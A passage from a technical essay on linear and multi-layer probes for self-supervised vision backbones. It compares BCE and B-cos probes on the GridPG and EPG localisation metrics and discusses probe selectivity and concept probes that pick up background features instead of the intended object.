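*Beyond Softmax* keeps the original softmax layer for the prediction and trains a separate sigmoid layer on the frozen backbone to supply the maps. This avoids any loss of accuracy, but the maps explain a layer that did not make the prediction, and the two layers could rely on different features. Its loss also differs from plain BCE because it gives the one right class as much total weight as the 999 wrong ones. A probe that gave every photograph the same logit would do best at 0 under this balanced loss, compared with −6.9 under plain BCE. The balancing therefore largely removes the pressure towards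 negative evidence that may have helped BCE in GridPG. A comparison of plain and balanced BCE on the same backbone would show how much of the gain depends on that pressure.

GridPG is also limited as a test of faithfulness because all nine photographs feed into every logit. Attribution in the wrong cell need not be an error, since the model may have found something sheep-like in the neighbouring picture. In his doctoral thesis, Böhle describes a stricter scheme that ensures the model did not use some input regions, so any attribution there is provably wrong. Unlike GridPG, this kind of test could show whether LRP describes a CE probe and a BCE probe equally well.

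EPG, by contrast, penalises faithful maps when the classifier relies on the background. If it recognises bighorn sheep partly by the rocks, for example, a faithful map must highlight the rocks, which lowers its EPG score. Maser and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have relied on the background where some of their B-cos maps were diffuse, because those maps follow exactly from the network's computation.

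Localisation also does not predict which maps people find helpful. Maser and colleagues showed 41 participants 50 pairs of maps each for the base-size DINOv3 model and asked which map in each pair better helped them understand the prediction. Participants preferred the B-cos maps to every alternative. Among the post-hoc methods, however, they preferred Integrated Gradients to AttnLRP, with an estimated win rate of 57%, although Integrated Gradients had scored 36.2% on GridPG and AttnLRP 62.0%. Preference does not measure faithfulness either, but the result shows that users may not notice or value a large difference in GridPG.

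Another experiment shows more directly how a localisation score can rise for the wrong reason. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, used labelled boxes to train a gate, a small layer that weights each position of the final feature map before classification. The gate learned to open inside the box. GradCAM maps played no part in the training, but they improved anyway. On a collection of bird photographs, a localisation score that compares the highlighted region with the labelled box rose from 0.584 to 0.715, at the same accuracy. (The BCE in this method trains the gate. The classes were still learned with CE, so it is not a test of the loss that "How to Probe" compares.)

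When Liang and colleagues gave each photograph the box of a different photograph, about a quarter of the gain remained, so a model can evidently improve its localisation score partly by learning where objects usually are. When they froze the backbone and retrained only the gate and the classification layer, about a tenth of the gain remained. This agrees with the GradCAM results for ordinary networks in "How to Probe", where retraining only the top of the network did not reliably help either. It does not affect the LRP results.

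Their most relevant control changed only how they computed the map. They kept the trained model and its predictions the same but blocked the part of the gradient that runs through the gate. On a ResNet-50, the localisation score fell only from 0.715 to 0.712, so the gain came from the features themselves. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, the apparent gain disappeared, so it had come from the gradient through the gate. There was no sign that Swin-T's features had become more focused on the object.

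## Choosing the depth: one linear layer or several

A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the backbone's features, which is enough if those sums can separate the classes. After supervised training they usually can, because the backbone was trained with a linear classification layer on top. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO train without class labels, so nothing in their training ensures that a weighted sum can distinguish a bighorn from an ibex. Gairola and colleagues reason that different classes may then share features, which makes their attribution maps overlap, and that a probe with several layers could separate the classes.

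A backbone might have one feature for ridged surfaces and one for tight curls. A bighorn's horn has both, an ibex's horn is ridged but not tightly curled, and a snail shell is curled but smooth. A linear probe has one weight per feature for "bighorn", so the bighorn's horn contributes the sum of the two weights. If that sum is positive, at least one weight must be too, so the ibex horn or the snail shell also counts as evidence for "bighorn". With any such weights, a grid of all three photographs will have some positive attribution in a wrong cell. A constant added to the logit could correct the classification but not the attribution map. With another layer, the probe can compute max(0, ridged + curled − 1), which is 1 for the bighorn's horn and 0 for the other two.

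### The B-cos layer

Gairola and colleagues built their multi-layer probes either from ordinary layers or from B-cos layers. Each unit in a B-cos layer computes

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where x is the input, ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length one, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product ŵ · x equals the length of x times that cosine, so the size of the output is the length of x times |cos|^B. With B = 1, the unit is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length one. A higher B suppresses inputs that point away from the weights.

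Two positions in a photograph might both have feature vectors of length 10, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 to the weights. A linear unit gives 9 and 3, whereas a B-cos unit with B = 2 gives 8.1 and 0.9. If the two positions lay in different cells of a grid, the better-matching cell's share of the total would rise from 75% to 90%.

The formula also shows why training aligns the weights with the input. An ordinary unit's output can increase because its weights grow. A B-cos unit's weights always have length one, so its output never exceeds the length of its input, and BCE training has to raise the correct logit by turning the weights towards the input. In a three-layer probe, the logit comes close to its maximum only if the weights in every layer align with their inputs.

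Böhle and colleagues illustrated the consequence with two small classification problems. Both included the same cluster of points, but the points to be separated from it differed. A linear classifier's best weights differed greatly between the problems because they depended on where the boundary had to run. At high B, the best weights were the same in both problems and described the cluster itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, increasing alignment by raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered one network's accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but improved localisation considerably.

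### What the extra layers did to accuracy and localisation

The results are clearest for Integrated Gradients on ordinary ResNet-50 backbones. The table compares linear BCE probes with three-layer B-cos probes on ImageNet. Values are percentages.

| Pretraining | Accuracy: linear | Accuracy: three-layer B-cos | GridPG: linear | GridPG: three-layer B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 69 | 83 |
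| BYOL | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83 | 85 |
| DINO | 70.6 | 73.1 | 70 | 89 |

Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points. GridPG rose by 14 points for MoCov2 and 19 for DINO, but by only 2 for BYOL, which started much higher. For these backbones, the user does not have to give up accuracy for better localisation, unlike Böhle and colleagues when they raised B in a whole network.

B-cos vision transformers also improved, though by less. With the base-size model, accuracy went from 77.3% to 79.7% and GridPG from 80.3% to 83.4%.

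The ResNet-50 comparison changes both the number of layers and the type of layer. Ordinary multi-layer probes help separate the two effects because they add depth without the pressure to align. They also raised accuracy, but their GridPG scores on ImageNet often fell, so depth alone did not improve the maps. "How to Probe" calls this fall consistent in its main text but reports it only for several cases in its appendix, so the weaker claim is safer. The scores probably fell because an ordinary unit can separate the classes by responding to whatever lies on the right side of a boundary, while a B-cos unit has to resemble its input. A lack of expressive power can't be the reason, since an ordinary hidden unit can solve the example of the horn and the snail shell. Testing a one-layer B-cos probe on the same ordinary backbones would show whether a single B-cos layer could achieve much of the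 gain.

On COCO and VOC, the EPG scores of ordinary multi-layer probes rose, a better result than on GridPG. The pictures may explain the difference. Most of a GridPG picture shows other classes, so a hidden unit that responds even weakly to many kinds of object lowers the score a lot. An everyday photograph usually contains fewer objects of other classes. This is a guess, but it gives a user reason to pick the test whose pictures most resemble the photographs they intend to use.

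Exceptions to these patterns include GradCAM and some of the cases with MoCov2. A plausible cause for GradCAM is that it averages each feature's gradient over all positions and uses the average as the feature's weight. This loses nothing with a linear probe, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but in a multi-layer probe the gradient varies by position, so averaging discards part of what the added layers do.

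LRP has no rules for B-cos layers, so it can't explain the B-cos probes. Anyone who relies on LRP would have to stay with ordinary layers or write a new rule. This matters because LRP with a linear BCE probe reached 92% on DINO, slightly more than the 89% that Integrated Gradients reached with three B-cos layers. The deeper probe's accuracy is 2.5 points higher, so the choice depends on whether that gain is worth changing the explanation method.

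### Pretraining B-cos backbones without labels

A B-cos probe on an ordinary backbone leaves most of the network unchanged, and the explanation map still depends on a post-hoc method such as Integrated Gradients. The backbone must also consist of B-cos layers for the map to follow exactly from the network's computation. Gairola and colleagues therefore trained B-cos versions of the ResNet-50 with MoCov2, BYOL and DINO.

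The conversion follows Böhle and colleagues' method, which replaces every convolution with a B-cos convolution and removes the additive constants from all layers, including the normalisation layers. Each pixel also gets six colour values instead of three: red, green, blue and one minus each of them. With only three values, a black pixel is all zeros and can't contribute to a weighted sum, which biases the maps towards bright regions.

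With linear BCE probes, the B-cos backbones were 1.2 to 3.1 points less accurate than the ordinary ones (65.4% against 66.9% for MoCov2, 68.1% against 69.3% for BYOL, and 67.5% against 70.6% for DINO). Their built-in maps are exact, but don't always localise better than post-hoc explanations of ordinary models. For instance, the built-in maps of the B-cos BYOL model scored 71% on GridPG, while Integrated Gradients scored 83% on its ordinary counterpart.

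### What a map reveals about the backbone

Even a linear probe doesn't isolate the backbone's contribution to the GridPG score. Gairola and colleagues trained two linear probes on the same supervised B-cos backbone, changing only the loss, and the probes scored 15% and 87%. The paper nonetheless describes a linear probe's map as a direct reflection of the backbone.

A map can be only loosely tied to the backbone, because a linear probe on a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class for only 49 positions. Unless many of the features are copies of each other, the weights can be chosen to produce any pattern over those positions for a single photograph. However, a linear probe must use the same weights for every photograph and every position. A multi-layer probe escapes part of this restriction, because the effective weight of a feature depends on the other features present. For example, ridges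 can count as evidence for "bighorn" next to a curl but as evidence against "bighorn" elsewhere.

With Integrated Gradients, BYOL has the highest GridPG score under linear probes, 13 points ahead of DINO, but DINO leads by 4 points with three B-cos layers. The order also depends on the attribution method. With linear BCE probes, BYOL ranks last of the three backbones under LRP and first under Integrated Gradients. A GridPG ranking of pretraining recipes therefore holds only for a given probe and attribution method.

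Researchers who study language models have debated a similar problem for years, although they usually judge probes by accuracy rather than by attribution maps. They train a probe on a model's internal activations to find out whether the model represents some property, such as a word's part of speech. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property from other information, so its success is weaker evidence that the model represents it.

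Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task, which pairs the inputs with random outputs, for example by giving every distinct word an arbitrary part-of-speech tag. Since the model can't have learned these tags, the probe has to learn them alone. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

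In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also reports higher selectivity for a linear probe (40.81%) than for a multi-layer one (24.43%). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends caution when selectivity is low, because the probe may have exploited spurious features.

A model's activations can help a probe learn the control task's random labels, contrary to what the method assumes. *Probing via Prompting* also identifies this weakness. Activations that identify each word precisely make it easier to memorise an arbitrary tag for it, so control accuracy partly measures the model. The same would apply to images, where features that single out one photograph help with any labelling. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing two probes on one backbone than for comparing backbones.

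Someone who deploys the backbone and the probe together can reply that it doesn't matter which of them detects a feature, because both are part of the classifier being explained. If a three-layer probe combines ridges and curls into a detector for bighorn horns, a map that highlights the horn describes the deployed model correctly, even if the backbone had no such detector. I think this is right when the goal is to explain a classifier's predictions, which is the main use Gairola and colleagues have in mind.

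DINO's rise to 89% with a deeper probe shows that its features contain enough information for a small network to localise classes well, but not that pretraining had already separated the classes in the backbone. Researchers who want to know whether the classes were already separate should start with the linear probe and treat the deeper one as a test of what can be extracted.

### When an accurate probe has learned something else

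Even a linear probe may not find the intended property. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats a linear probe's success as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a concept, because if the labels correlate with style, the probe may pick up style instead.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured the problem on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained linear probes to detect 148 concepts, such as "horse" or "car", each from 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. They then collected photographs without a horse that the horse probe had misclassified as containing one, and trained a second probe to tell these from other photographs without a horse. The second probe's training photographs contained no horses, so it could learn only what tends to accompany them, such as grass or a fence. On new photographs, half of them with the concept, probes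 trained this way were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

The two kinds of probe also had similar weights. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that often occur in the same room. Much of the normal probes' accuracy therefore seems to come from the surroundings.

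Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues checked this by replacing the background of the test photographs with random scenes. They also measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the object's outline, which is EPG with outlines instead of boxes. Among probes with the same weights at every position, as in "How to Probe", the normal ones fell from 84.8% accuracy on the original photographs to 57.1% on the altered ones, and 18.6% of their positive attribution lay inside the outlines. Probes trained to match the outlines were less accurate on the original photographs, at 72.8%, but more accurate on the altered ones, at 60.7%, and 22.5% of their positive attribution lay inside the outlines. The unnatural look of a pasted background may account for some of the fall, but it would not explain why the probes trained on outlines became the more accurate ones.

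If a concept probe labelled "horse" responds to grass, the label is wrong, and so is every explanation that uses it. When a bighorn classifier responds to rocks, however, a map that highlights the rocks is correct and the classifier is at fault. The replaced backgrounds are therefore a useful addition to GridPG for classification probes, because they show whether a deeper probe's accuracy comes from the animal or the scenery.

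The size of the training set also matters. With 100 photographs and far more activations than photographs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate every concept perfectly in training. No finite weights then minimise BCE, because scaling them up always lowers it further, and the direction in which they grow depends on the optimiser. Adam produced noticeably different weights from plain gradient descent. BCE constrains a linear probe's weights much more tightly on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. With only a few hundred photographs, BCE may not determine the map, and adding layers allows even more sets of weights to fit the data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested only linear probes, but they expect non-linear ones to be harder to interpret and evaluate, even where these capture a concept better.
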